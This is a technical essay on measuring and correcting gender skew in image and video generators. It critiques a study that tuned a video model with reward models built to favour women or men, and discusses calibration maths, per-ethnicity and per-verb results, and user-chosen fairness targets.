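A looser test may be good enough for single prompts. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's technical report on one of its image generators, counts the prompts whose images all show the same perceived gender. A prompt passes this test if its images show more than one perceived gender, in any proportion. If a generator shows 90% men, a set of four images will contain only one gender about 66% of the time. At 70% men this falls to 25%, and at an equal split it is still 12.5%. Most of the gain in variety therefore comes well before an equal split. A developer could reasonably combine a precise target for the whole output with a limit on how often a single prompt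 produces people of only one gender.

### People whom the scale leaves out

PBS_G has no category for people who are neither men nor women, or whose gender viewers can't tell. The score is zero for forty men, forty women and twenty unclear figures, and also for five men, five women and ninety unclear figures. With only two labels, the labelling model has to classify a cyclist in a helmet, filmed from behind, as a man or a woman, and its choice may reflect only the gender it associates with cycling.

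Cai and colleagues list "non-binary person" among their gender terms, but neither PBS_G nor the reward gap uses it. Human labelling can also leave out non-binary people. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), people could label faces from Google Images as female, male or non-binary. About 2% of the judgements were "non-binary". The researchers excluded these from the main analysis and collected new judgements until each face had three labels of "male" or "female". Official labour figures can't provide a target for non-binary people because the counts of men and women add up to the total.

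Adding a third share for non-binary people to the target is difficult because being non-binary is a matter of identity, and no particular appearance establishes it. A reward for visibly non-binary people would in effect reward whatever look the labelling model associates with the term. A share for "unclear" is easier to justify because it describes only what viewers can tell, and a figure of unclear gender is arguably the most literal answer to a prompt that omits gender. Auditors should at least report men, women and unclear figures separately. Otherwise, tuning could replace the unclear figures with obvious women unnoticed.

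### Letting the user set the target

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, propose letting the user choose the target. They argue that people reasonably disagree about what fair representation requires, and that existing corrections usually build in one answer without stating it. Their system records the user's target and compares the output with it, so that others can inspect the choice and object to it.

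The method changes the prompts and leaves the generator as it is. A user can ask for an equal split, the real proportions in a country or the world, or some other mix. For real proportions, the language model GPT-4o supplies percentages for the occupation, with sources and a confidence score. The program then divides the N images among more specific prompts, so that about q_i × N images come from a prompt that names group i, where q_i is that group's target share. For ten images of a carpenter with an equal gender target, five prompts would ask for a woman and five for a man. When GPT-4o has no reliable figures, as for "a friendly person", the program uses an equal split across six skin types.

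The experiments measured skin tone, for 30 occupations and six other prompts, with 50 images per prompt in each setting. In the main generator's untouched output for high-status jobs such as doctor and judge, one light skin type accounted for 69% of the images and the two darkest types for under 2%. With an equal target, these shares became 27% and 30%. To measure the remaining error, Nizam and Davis grouped the skin types into light, medium and dark and computed

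error = Σ (p_i − q_i)²,

where p_i is the observed share of each group and q_i is the target, here one third. The average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030. On three other generators it fell by between 69% and 91%.

Two earlier methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, also leave the generator's own settings unchanged, and both overshot. Dark skin made up 78% of EntiGen's images for high-status jobs, and both methods produced a less equal split than the unmodified generator. Nizam and Davis think the generator responds strongly to requests for dark skin and only weakly to requests for light skin. Corrections other than reward models evidently also risk reversing a skew.

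These results are good evidence that a user can shift the output, but weaker evidence that the output matches the requested share. For occupations, the program set its targets by race or ethnicity, but the error compares skin tones with an even three-way split. An equal mix of ethnic groups need not produce equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin. The experiments also did not test real-world shares on their own. The nearest setting was halfway between GPT-4o's figures and an equal split.

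For the carpenters and nurses above, that halfway target would mean 73% men among carpenters and 31% among nurses, so the carpenters would need a moderate correction and the nurses almost none. Nizam and Davis offer only example pictures for gender. In these, librarians and social workers look mostly female by default and more mixed under an equal target. Since women are 85% of US librarians, a user who preferred real shares might have wanted little or no change.

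User-set targets are awkward to combine with reward-model tuning, because tuning changes the default for everyone, while a prompt can change with each request. A developer could tune several versions of the generator, or tune one and let users override it. Most users will probably never set a target, though, so the developer still has to choose a default. Nizam and Davis used world figures for theirs where available.

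### What viewers want and what images do to them

Surveys asking people what mix they want generators to show would help, but they seem to be scarce. Nizam and Davis leave the question of how users would set targets to future work. Preference collections such as Pick-a-Pic don't show what mix people want. A person could prefer the picture of the man in each of ten pairs, perhaps for the lighting, and still want half of a set of ten pictures to show women. Guilbeault and colleagues had 2,500 people rate which gender they most expected in thousands of social categories, but someone can expect a nurse to be a woman without wanting every picture of a nurse to show one.

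There is better evidence that images affect beliefs. Guilbeault and colleagues first compared Google Images with US labour statistics for 685 occupations, using a scale that works like PBS_G. The average was 0.08 (54% men) in the statistics and 0.15 (57.5% men) in the images. They then ran an experiment with 423 Americans. People in one group each searched Google for images of 22 occupations, people in another each searched Google News for text about 22 occupations, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples. All participants rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, from −1 (women) to 1 (men).

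The image group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from zero than the other two groups' ratings, and the text group did not differ from the control group. For "model", the average rating was −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after image searches. The image group also scored higher than the control group on a separate test of automatic associations between men and science, and still did three days later, though the researchers treat this part as only suggestive.

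Random assignment makes this good evidence that image searches can strengthen gender associations, although the average effect of 0.06 is small on a two-unit scale. Pictures that viewers know are generated might also affect them differently from search results.

The experiment can't show which target is best, because everyone in the image group saw whatever Google returned, and no group saw a balanced set or one matched to labour statistics. It also measured how strongly people link a job with a gender, but not whether they are right. Equal shares look attractive if the aim is to weaken associations, but real shares look better for accurate beliefs, since a viewer who concludes that half of all carpenters are women has learned something false. To compare the targets, researchers would need to show randomly chosen groups different mixes, then measure the strength and accuracy of their beliefs,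 and ideally some later decision such as whom they would hire. The results do count against leaving the default alone where it exaggerates a real imbalance, because both aims then require a correction in the same direction.

### Who should decide

With so little evidence on outcomes, choosing a target is mostly a value judgement. Cai and colleagues write that equitable representation depends on context, and they urge practitioners to consult the communities these systems affect instead of relying on automatic optimisation alone. They do not explain how a developer should choose those communities or handle disagreement between them. Both would be hard for a generator with users worldwide.

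Reward models learn from human choices, but they may be a poor substitute for consultation. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models for text score the possible answers to opinion-survey questions, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The scores matched some groups' opinions better than others, and the order of the groups was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education, which the developers are unlikely to have intended. Prompting the models to favour a particular group's views did not remove the biases. Image reward models may behave differently, but a developer shouldn't assume that a large set of preference labels represents everyone equally.

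Users have a strong claim to choose the share of women and men in pictures they make for themselves. But other people will see many generated pictures in advertisements, lessons and news articles, and they have no say in the user's settings. A user could also set a target that excludes a group, as Nizam and Davis acknowledge. So it seems sensible for the developer to consult widely, publish a default target with its level and the reasons for it, and let users override it within limits.

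Equal shares of women and men are a natural target for prompts that name no occupation, because the population is also split about equally. For prompts that name an occupation, the developer should at least check whether the generator's default share of women already lies between 50% and the real share in that occupation before deciding which gender to reward.

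## Building the counter-biased reward model and setting its strength

If 90% of the people a generator depicts are men and the target is an equal split, the reward model should favour women. The right strength is harder to determine, because a weak preference leaves most of the skew in place and a strong one can replace it with the opposite skew. Cai and colleagues used the most one-sided labels possible and relied on the length of training to determine how far the output shifted. Standard theory offers a way to calculate the strength in advance, although their method departs from it in several places.

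### The recipe

Cai and colleagues began with the FLUX pictures from their audit of reward models, 100 of men and 100 of women for each combination of verb and ethnic group. Within each combination, they paired every picture of a man with every picture of a woman, so both pictures in a pair might show an Indian person sweeping. This gives 42 × 7 × 100 × 100 = 2.94 million pairs. The pairs reuse 58,800 pictures, each appearing 100 times, so the data are less varied than 2.94 million pairs of distinct pictures would be.

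Each pair's prompt gives the ethnicity and the activity but refers to the subject only as a "person". The woman's picture is always marked as preferred in the data for RM_W, and the man's in the data for RM_M. No annotator compared the pictures, so in RM_W's data a blurred picture of a woman is preferred to a sharp picture of a man.

To improve coverage of pictures without faces, Cai and colleagues also added 537,660 pairs of them from HPDv2, about 15% of the total. These pairs presumably kept their human labels. If so, they are the only part of the data with information about picture quality, and none of it concerns faces.

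Both reward models started from CLIP and were trained with the published HPSv2 code for one epoch, or one pass through the data. The paper reports 23,000 steps with a batch size of 16, which would cover only 368,000 pairs, about a tenth of the data. If eight processors each handled 16 pairs per step, the same number of steps would cover 2.944 million pairs. This is probably what happened, since that total almost exactly matches the number of man-woman pairs, though it is too small to include the face-free pairs as well. The discrepancy matters because longer training on such one-sided labels produces a stronger preference.

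For the last stage, tuning the video generator VCM-VC2, Cai and colleagues used code from Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *T2V-Turbo*, a method for making video generators both faster and better. The method trains a consistency model, which learns to jump from a noisy clip to a clean one in a single step by copying a slower "teacher" model. Li and colleagues add reward to this copying process and minimise

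L = L_copy − β_img · J_img − β_vid · J_vid.

L_copy is large when the model's jumps from two nearby points on the teacher's path lead to different clean clips. J_img is the sum of an image reward model's scores for six randomly chosen frames, J_vid is the score from a video reward model, and the two β values are weights. Because the clip comes from a single jump, the program can backpropagate the scores through just that jump, which takes far less memory than backpropagating through a long chain of steps.

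Cai and colleagues set the reward weight to 1 and tuned for 200 steps on clips from WebVid-10M, while Li and colleagues had trained for 10,000 steps. Cai and colleagues call the other term in the objective a diffusion loss, but in the method they follow, that term is the copying loss described above.

### Scores on the training pictures

After training, the two reward models differed clearly in their reward gaps. A positive gap means higher average scores for men.

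| Reward model | Average gap | Lowest ethnic group | Highest ethnic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, before training | −0.07 | East Asian, −0.13 | White, +0.03 |
| RM_M | +1.53 | East Asian, +1.43 | White, +1.63 |
| RM_W | −0.74 | Indian, −0.88 | East Asian, −0.63 |

In the paper's table, the change of −2.27 printed beside RM_W is measured from RM_M, while the change printed for RM_M is measured from CLIP. Relative to CLIP, RM_W changed by only −0.67.

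Cai and colleagues apparently measured these gaps on the pictures they had trained on. The CLIP row is identical to the one in their earlier audit, so the test pictures are the audit pictures. Reaching 2.94 million pairs also requires all 100 men and all 100 women in every combination, which leaves none for testing. The paper describes no held-out set. The gaps therefore show that the models learned their training labels, but are little evidence of how they would score new pictures. During tuning, the reward model has to score frames from VCM-VC2, which differ even more from the training pictures.

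RM_W's preference looks modest even on familiar pictures. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.74 means that a randomly chosen picture of a woman outscores one of a man about 70% of the time, although the picture of the woman was the preferred one in every training pair. The figure within a single activity could be higher, because the paper doesn't specify whether scores were standardised within each activity or across all of them, and standardising across all of them would include differences between activities in the spread.

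It is also odd that RM_M moved more than twice as far from CLIP as RM_W did. Both were trained on the same man-woman pairs with the labels swapped, so their results should roughly mirror each other. CLIP's slight initial lean towards women can't explain the difference, since it should have given RM_W a small head start. Retraining each model with different random seeds would show whether chance played a part. It would also help to report the share of unseen pairs in which the woman scores higher, because that share doesn't depend on how the scores are standardised.

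### From labels to a score difference

The usual model of preference labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning. Let d be the woman's score minus the man's. The model's probability that the woman wins is

P(woman preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

At d = 0 she wins half the time, and at d = 2.2 she wins about 90% of the time.

Suppose that a fraction q of the man-woman pairs prefer the woman and the rest prefer the man. Write P for the probability above. Training minimises the average penalty for wrong predictions,

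−q · ln P − (1 − q) · ln(1 − P).

The slope of this penalty with respect to d is P − q. The penalty is therefore lowest when P = q, meaning that the model predicts a win for the woman exactly as often as she wins in the data. Solving for d gives

d = ln(q / (1 − q)).

The best difference is zero when q = 0.5, about 1.1 when q = 0.75, and about 2.2 when q = 0.9. A developer who controls the labels can in principle set the size of the preference by choosing q.

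Cai and colleagues chose q = 1 for RM_W, where the formula breaks down because the slope, P − 1, is negative for every finite d. A larger difference therefore always lowers the penalty further. (CLIP's similarity scores have an upper limit, but it is too high to matter here.) The strength of the preference then depends on when training stops, along with the learning rate and similar settings.

The growth of d slows as training continues. If training adjusted d directly, d would increase roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the training time would add about ln 2, or 0.69. A real network adjusts millions of parameters that affect d indirectly, so it won't follow this rule exactly. But "one epoch" is still an arbitrary choice of strength. Someone who made 200 pictures per prompt instead of 100 would have four times as many pairs in an epoch and would end up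 with a larger d, even though both datasets encode the same preference.

### From a score difference to a male share

The next step is to work out how a score difference changes the generator's output. Theory usually assumes that tuning maximises

average reward − b × KL,

where KL is the distance from the original generator and b is the weight of the KL penalty. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, include a proof of the standard solution: the best tuned distribution multiplies the original probability of each output x by e^(r(x)/b), where r(x) is its reward, and then rescales everything to add up to 1.

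Suppose for simplicity that every clip of a woman scores d more than every clip of a man. Tuning then divides the ratio of men to women by e^(d/b). If p is the male share, the log-odds of a man are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at an even split and positive when men are the majority. Tuning therefore lowers the log-odds by exactly d/b.

VCM-VC2 starts at 90.2% men, a ratio of about 9.2 to 1, with log-odds of 2.22. To reach an even split, d/b must equal 2.22. Combining this with the Bradley–Terry formula gives the share of pairs that should prefer the woman:

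q = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.22b)).

This is about 0.90 at b = 1 and about 0.555 at b = 0.1. The table shows what would happen with other mixtures.

| Pairs preferring the woman | Score difference d | Male share at b = 1 | Male share at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 55.5% | 0.22 | 88% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 86% | 14% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 50% | under 0.1% |
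| 99% | 4.60 | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 100% | no finite optimum | depends on training length | depends on training length |

The same set of preference pairs can thus leave a large male majority or remove men almost entirely, depending on the penalty weight b. A developer who copies a mixture from a paper but uses a different penalty weight can end up with a very different gender balance.

At b = 1, the share of pairs that must prefer the woman equals the generator's starting share of men. For other targets, 2.22 is replaced by the starting log-odds minus the target log-odds. In the earlier carpenter example, the generator shows 90% men and the real US share is 97%. Matching the real share at b = 1 would require the woman to win only 22% of pairs, so the reward would have to favour men.

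The variation in scores within each gender can matter as much as the averages. If the scores for men and women follow bell curves with standard deviations s_m and s_w, the log-odds of a man change by a further (s_m² − s_w²) / (2b²). If men and women have equal average scores, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for men and 0.2 for women, the effect is negligible at b = 1. At b = 0.1, the log-odds fall by 1.5, and the male share drops from 90% to 67%. This happens because a weak penalty lets tuning concentrate on the highest-scoring clips, and the group with more varied scores supplies more of those. This may partly explain why HPSv2.1 and PickScore cut the male share so much despite average gaps close to zero. Checking this would require the spread of scores for each gender, which the published averages don't include.

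### Where the actual method differs

Cai and colleagues' settings don't fit these formulas. Their objective has no explicit KL penalty, so their reward weight of 1 is not b = 1. The copying loss holds the generator back by penalising clips that stray from the teacher's path, but it measures differences between individual clips, and nobody has worked out what KL weight would have the same effect.

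The method also follows the gradient of the reward, adjusting the generator's settings a little at each step, rather than drawing clips from the tilted distribution that Moitra and colleagues describe. The formula describes the end point of a successful optimisation, and 200 steps may stop well short of it. Two runs with the same reward model and weight could produce quite different male shares if one ran for 200 steps and the other for 2,000.

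The units are also easy to get wrong. CLIP-style training usually multiplies the similarity between picture and text by a large factor, about 100 in the original CLIP, before comparing two pictures. Cai and colleagues write that they used the CLIP score as the reward. If this was the raw similarity, a difference of 2.2 during reward training would be only 0.022 during tuning. The reward gaps of +1.53 and −0.74 can't replace d either, because standardising the scores removes their original scale.

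Li and colleagues tune the generator on real WebVid clips. Each step adds noise to a clip and has the generator recover a clean one. When the noise is light, the person in the clip is still recognisable, so the gradient can probably alter only details such as hair or skin. Heavy noise leaves open whether a man or a woman will appear. The captions also come from WebVid. Some mention a man or a woman and others describe scenes without people, whereas the idealised calculation assumes that tuning uses prompts like those in the audit, which leave gender unstated.

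The formulas are still useful for planning because they show which quantities have to be balanced against each other and roughly how sensitive the result will be. They can't replace counting men and women in the tuned generator's clips.

### Parity as a point on the way

A generator tuned only on a reward that always favours women would move past an even split towards showing only women. If each clip of a woman scores d higher than a clip of a man, the average reward is a constant plus d times the share of women. Moving from 10% women to 20% therefore raises the average reward by the same amount as moving from 50% to 60%, and the reward is highest when every clip shows a woman.

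With a KL penalty, the best result can fall somewhere in between. The table uses VCM-VC2's starting share with d = 2.22 and b = 1, the values calculated above for an even split.

| Share of women | Reward | KL charge | Reward minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 1.11 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 1.66 | 1.20 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 2.22 | 2.32 | −0.10 |

The total peaks at 50% women only because we chose d to match b and the starting share. The reward keeps increasing down the whole table, and the penalty depends on the distance from the original generator, not from the target. If the developer halves b and changes nothing else, the peak moves to about 90% women. If a different generator starts at 70% men, the same reward and penalty will take it to about 80% women.

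A developer without a calibrated penalty can check the male share during tuning, using several hundred clips each time, and stop when it reaches the target. This works, but if tuning is still improving something else at that point, such as picture quality, the developer has to give up the remaining improvement or overshoot the target. A reward that is highest at the target share would avoid this tradeoff, but it would have to depend on the mix of outputs, not just on each clip.

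### One push for two verbs

Calibration is harder when the generator's initial gender skew differs between verbs. Suppose that men make up 98% of the people a generator shows fishing and 60% of those it shows baking, and that the reward lowers the log-odds of a man by 2.2 for both.

| Verb | Male share before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Male share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 98% | 3.9 | 1.7 | 84% |
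| Bake | 60% | 0.4 | −1.8 | 14% |
| Average | 79% | | | 49% |

The average is now almost exactly even, but neither verb is close to balanced. Fishing is still strongly male, and baking has gone from a mild male majority to a large female one. The two verbs were on average 29 points from an even split before tuning and are 35 points from it afterwards. By that measure the correction made things worse, but averaging PBS_G over verbs would make it look like a success.

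Baking also moved by 46 percentage points and fishing by only 14, although both received the same change in log-odds. Such a change shifts the male share most near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. Ranking these verbs by the change in PBS_G would make baking look much more sensitive to tuning, although they differed only in their starting share.

A reward model takes both the prompt and the picture as input, so it could learn a different preference for each verb. At b = 1, an even split would require the woman to win 98% of the fishing pairs and 60% of the baking pairs. Cai and colleagues know the verb for every pair, so they could have set these win rates, but they made the woman win every pair.

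Log-odds are also hardest to estimate for strongly skewed verbs. If a generator's true share is 98% men, a sample of 70 clips per verb, as in their audit, will contain no women about a quarter of the time, making the estimated log-odds infinite. Even with 385 clips, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.7, so a correction based on it could leave the share of men anywhere from one-third to two-thirds. A developer should therefore expect to correct, measure again and correct once more.

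### What the reward model may learn in place of gender

The reward model's labels separate pictures that FLUX drew for the word "woman" from pictures that it drew for the word "man". Any feature that differs between the two sets can therefore help the model predict the label, including long hair, make-up, jewellery, brighter clothes, a slimmer build or softer light. Pairing by verb and ethnicity rules out differences in activity and ethnicity, but leaves these other differences. Pairing each man with 100 women averages out the quirks of single pictures, but not systematic differences between the sets.

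Some reliance on visual cues is unavoidable, since viewers also judge gender from hair, face, build and clothes. It becomes a shortcut when the reward model relies so heavily on one cue that tuning can raise the reward without showing a woman. For example, the generator might give men long hair. It might also make women look more stereotypically feminine, because a woman with long hair and a dress would score higher than one with short hair and overalls. PBS_G would not show this change, because it would count both as women.

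The labelling models could miss the problem if they also treat long hair as a strong sign of a woman. They would then label some long-haired men as women, and the measured male share would fall as planned. This is another reason to repeat the human check on the tuned generator's clips.

A better test could follow the approach of Abdel Magid and colleagues. One of their sets of matched pictures, CausalFace, varies race, gender, age and pose. They fitted a regression to the scores to estimate how much race, gender and the combination of the two each contribute. A developer could apply this approach to hair by making pictures of men and women with short and long hair doing the same activity, then comparing the average scores. Suppose the results were as follows (the numbers are invented).

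| | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Woman | 0.2 | 1.8 |

In a typical set of pictures, where most men have short hair and most women have long hair, this reward model would appear to favour women by nearly 1.8. Gender accounts for 0.2 of that, and hair for the rest. A generator could gain eight times as much reward by lengthening a man's hair as by replacing him with a woman whose hair is the same length. Clothing, make-up and lighting each need a similar comparison. An easier check is to cover the hair or clothes and score the picture again, though the covered patch can itself affect the score.

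Training on pictures from a single image generator is a subtler risk. All the men and women in the training pairs come from FLUX, so a general FLUX style can't predict which picture won. But the reward model has learned what women look like only from FLUX's polished still pictures. Frames from VCM-VC2 are likely to look different, especially the one-jump predictions that the reward model scores during tuning. On those frames, its preference could weaken, or it could respond to something irrelevant. Developers should measure the reward gap again on real photographs, on pictures from at least one other generator, and above all on frames from the video generator they plan to tune. Leaving a few verbs out of training would show whether the preference carries over to new activities.

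Some effects of tuning may be unrelated to the reward model's learned preferences. To see what optimisation does by itself, Abdel Magid and colleagues included a control reward that only encouraged fine detail in the picture and had not been trained on any images. For a counter-biased reward model, a natural control would be a third model trained on the same pairs with random labels. If tuning against that model also changed the male share, the labels could not account for all of RM_W's effect.

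Adding same-gender pairs to the training data could help prevent shortcuts, such as scoring hair length instead of gender. If long-haired and short-haired women each win half the time when paired with each other, the best score difference between them under the Bradley–Terry formula is zero. The same applies to pairs of men. Adding pairs in which a short-haired woman beats a long-haired man would further separate gender from hair length. Same-gender pairs with human quality labels would also restore some of the information about good pictures of people that the man-woman pairs lack.

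The prompts need variety for a similar reason. Every man-woman pair in RM_W's training data has a prompt that says "person", and a man is never the right answer. The model might well score a woman higher even when the prompt asks for a man. Adding pairs whose prompts say "man" or "woman", with the matching picture as the winner, would guard against this.

### The mixture that Cai and colleagues did not try

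Cai and colleagues suggest that a developer could adjust the proportions of man-preferring and woman-preferring pairs to minimize the tuned generator's overall bias. They describe a continuous range of settings and "fine-grained modulation", but they trained reward models only at the two extremes, with the woman winning either every pair or none. Their results therefore show the direction of the effect, not how the male share changes between the extremes or whether it changes smoothly.

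In the idealised calculation, the useful range could be narrow. To bring VCM-VC2 to between 40% and 60% men at b = 1, the woman would have to win between 86% and 93% of pairs, a comfortable margin. At b = 0.1, she would have to win between 54.5% and 56.5%. A developer who tried mixtures in steps of ten percentage points would see the share of men fall from 90% to 14% in one step, and might conclude that the method can only reverse the skew, not balance it.

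Datasets in which women win about 90% of the pairs could have very different effects on the generator, depending on which pairs men win. If a developer flipped the labels of a random tenth of the pairs, nearly every woman would win most of her comparisons and lose a few, because each picture appears in 100 pairs, and the model could only learn the average. If the developer instead chose a tenth of the women and made them lose every comparison, the model could learn what those women have in common. If men won all the pairs for four of the 42 verbs, the model could learn to favour men for those verbs and women for the rest.

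Adjusting the weight of the penalty or the reward may be an easier way to set the strength than changing the mixture. In the idealised theory only d/b matters, so a developer could keep a single reward model, measure its raw score difference on suitable clips, and then adjust either weight. Li and colleagues' objective already combines two reward models with separate weights, so one could handle picture quality while a counter-biased one with a small weight handled gender. With tuning runs of 200 steps, trying several weights would probably take much less compute than training a new reward model for every mixture.

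A direct test of the proposal would need perhaps five reward models, with the woman winning 50%, 60%, 75%, 90% and 100% of pairs, and the same tuning for each. The 50% model would show any drift unrelated to the preference. To show whether developers can reliably reach a chosen point between the extremes, the test would also need to repeat each run with a few random seeds and report the male share for every verb, not just the average.

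## Whether the steered generator was balanced or reversed

Cai and colleagues tuned VCM-VC2 separately against five reward models and tested each version on the 294 audit prompts. Tuning against the woman-preferring reward model, RM_W, lowered the share of men in the generator's clips from 90% to 65%. Men still outnumber women by nearly two to one, so the tuned generator is under-corrected if the target is an equal split.

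| Tuned against | PBS_G | Male share | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VCM-VC2 as it was) | 0.80 | 90% | 9.2 |
| RM_W | 0.31 | 65% | 1.9 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.23 | 61% | 1.6 |
| PickScore | 0.37 | 69% | 2.2 |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.91 | 96% | 22 |
| RM_M | 0.96 | 98% | 47 |

With 2,940 clips per version, sampling error is less than two points either way. The paper gives significance tests for the three existing reward models, and all three average changes are clearly significant. It gives none for RM_W or RM_M, but a fall of 25 points is far too large to come from random variation in the starting noise. Random variation in the tuning is harder to rule out, because the paper reports one result per reward model and no repeated tuning runs.

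Cai and colleagues write that the RM_W result gives "markedly more balanced portrayals" and also that it shows "a strong shift toward woman-preference bias", which don't fit together well. The portrayals are more balanced if that means closer to equal. But "woman-preference bias" is right only about the direction of the change, because the tuned generator's average is 0.31 and a preference for women is a score below zero on their scale.

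Labelling errors are unlikely to change this conclusion. A balanced generator would measure as 65% men only if the labelling models mislabelled women as men about 31 percentage points more often than they mislabelled men as women. The opposite error is easier to imagine, since tuning could produce long-haired men whom the models label as women. The true share of men would then be above 65%.

A more serious limit is that the 65% male share was measured after 200 tuning steps. RM_W always favours women, so nothing in the reward would stop the shift at an equal split, and the paper doesn't report the male share at any other step. As an illustration, if the log-odds of a man kept falling at the same average rate, the generator would reach an equal split after about 280 steps and show 90% women after about 560. The real rate surely varies, but the same method could plausibly give an under-corrected,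 balanced or reversed generator depending on when the developer stops tuning.

### The result for each ethnic group

Men remained the majority in all seven ethnic groups after tuning against RM_W.

| Prompts about | Before | RM_W | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 90% | 67% | 57% | 67% |
| Black people | 89% | 70% | 62% | 67% |
| Latino people | 93% | 67% | 69% | 86% |
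| East Asian people | 86% | 55% | 58% | 57% |
| Southeast Asian people | 90% | 63% | 68% | 73% |
| Indian people | 93% | 67% | 57% | 63% |
| Middle Eastern people | 90% | 69% | 59% | 68% |

(One of the paper's tables prints the starting score for Latino prompts as 0.809 and two others as 0.869. The higher figure fits the printed average better, so the table above uses it.)

East Asian prompts came closest to an equal split, at 55% men. With 420 clips per group, the margin of error is just under five points, so this group is on the border between balanced and under-corrected. It also started closer to an equal split, with men in 86% of its clips before tuning. In log-odds, which account for different starting points, the shift for East Asian prompts was about average (−1.6). The shift was largest for Latino prompts (−2.0) and smallest for Black prompts (−1.2).

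A user who types "a person" without an ethnicity will mostly see White people, so the best estimate of the gender mix that user will see is the White row's 67% men. Cai and colleagues don't report a gender mix for such prompts after tuning against RM_W.

RM_W's results were fairly even across the groups, and much more even than PickScore's, which left Latino prompts at 86% men. But HPSv2.1 was about as even as RM_W and came closer to an equal split in four of the seven groups, although only RM_W was designed to correct gender skew.

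### Which verbs moved most

The averages could hide a reversal for individual verbs, as in the earlier example of fishing and baking. Cai and colleagues plot all 42 verbs on circular charts but don't print the values, so the paper doesn't establish how many verbs ended up with more women than men.

Some verbs probably ended up with a female majority. If tuning had lowered the log-odds of a man by 1.6 for every verb, any verb that started below about 83% men would have reversed in this way. The charts seem to list the verbs in order of their starting scores, because the verbs at the far end of each group's chart are mostly in alphabetical order, as they would be if many were tied at 100% men. If so, VCM-VC2 already showed the most women for stretching, sleeping, shopping, kicking and praying, so these verbs are the most likely to have reversed. The charts' values alone couldn't confirm this,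 because each verb has only 70 clips across the seven groups. A verb's male share would have to fall below about 38% before an auditor could call it reversed with much confidence.

In their 2025 preprint, Cai and colleagues rank the verbs by sensitivity, which is the change in a verb's PBS_G divided by the reward model's own gap for that verb. They name sleep, stretch and read as the most sensitive under both RM_W and RM_M, but their rankings fully support this only for sleep.

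| Verb | Rank under RM_W | Rank under RM_M | Place in the apparent starting order (1 = fewest men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleep | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| read | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| jump | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| run | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| stretch | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| pray | 18 | 3 | 5 |

The RM_M ranking probably reflects each verb's starting share of men more than anything else about the verb. A verb that already shows 100% men can't become more male. The ten most sensitive verbs under RM_M are all among the eleven that apparently had the most women at the start, while verbs that started near 100% men, such as run and kneel, rank close to the bottom.

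The RM_W ranking is harder to explain this way. Run seems to have started with very few women but ranks fourth, and stretch started with the most but ranks seventeenth. The activity may matter, but the measure could also be responsible, because it divides by the reward gap and so gives large values when the gap is small. If two verbs each move by −0.5 and the reward gaps are −0.4 and −1.0, the first gets a sensitivity of 1.25 and the second 0.5, even though viewers would see the same change in both. The plain change in male share would be more useful to a developer who wants to know which verbs need checking.

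### A small reward gap and a large shift

With RM_W and RM_M included, the earlier pattern holds: each shift matched the sign of the reward gap but not its size.

| Reward model | Reward gap | Change in male share | Change in log-odds of a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM_M | +1.53 | +8 points | +1.6 |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | +5 points | +0.9 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | −29 points | −1.8 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | −22 points | −1.4 |
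| RM_W | −0.74 | −25 points | −1.6 |

HPSv2.1 has less than a seventh of RM_W's reward gap, yet it moved the generator further. The two tuned generators differ by about four points, which is more than sampling error would explain, although repeating the tuning might change the difference.

The ceiling explains why RM_M appears so weak in percentage points. The generator started at 90% men and could rise by only ten points. In log-odds, RM_M and RM_W moved it by almost the same amount in opposite directions, as their mirrored labels would lead one to expect. Their reward gaps had suggested that RM_M was twice as strong. So the tuning results look more orderly than the gaps do, at least for this pair. (The RM_M figure is the less certain of the two, since it rests on about 60 clips of women, and a few labelling errors would change it noticeably.)

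The results by ethnic group make the reward gap look even less useful. PickScore's preference for women was largest for Latino people, but tuning against it moved Latino prompts the least. It favoured men among Indian people, yet the male share for Indian prompts fell from 93% to 63%, the largest drop for any group. HPSv2.1's gap for Indian people is practically zero, but Indian prompts again moved the most.

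There are several possible explanations, and Cai and colleagues don't test any of them directly:

- The gaps use standardised scores, while tuning uses raw ones. If HPSv2.1's raw scores vary much more from picture to picture than RM_W's do, a small standardised gap could be a large raw one. The spread would have to be over seven times as large to make the two raw gaps equal, which seems like a lot to ask of two models that both started from CLIP.
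- A reward model may favour a style that happens to go with women in this generator's clips. Suppose HPSv2.1 likes soft light and bright colours, and VCM-VC2 tends to draw women that way. Tuning for the style would then bring women with it. The test pictures would not reveal this if FLUX draws men and women with equal polish.
- RM_W may work less well on video frames than on the pictures it was trained on. All the man-woman pairs in its training data were FLUX stills, whereas the collections behind the older reward models include pictures from many generators.
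- The generator may have found ways to please RM_W without showing a woman, such as giving men longer hair.
- The spread of scores within each gender can matter as well as the average, as the earlier calculation showed.

The second explanation is only a guess, but it seems the most promising because it could also account for the odd results by ethnic group. A preference for a certain look needn't be related to how a reward model scores Indian men against Indian women in FLUX pictures.

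Part of the shift towards women may also come from tuning itself, whatever the reward. This can't explain all of it, because tuning with either HPSv2.0 or RM_M made the generator more male. Estimating the size of this effect would require a run against a neutral reward model.

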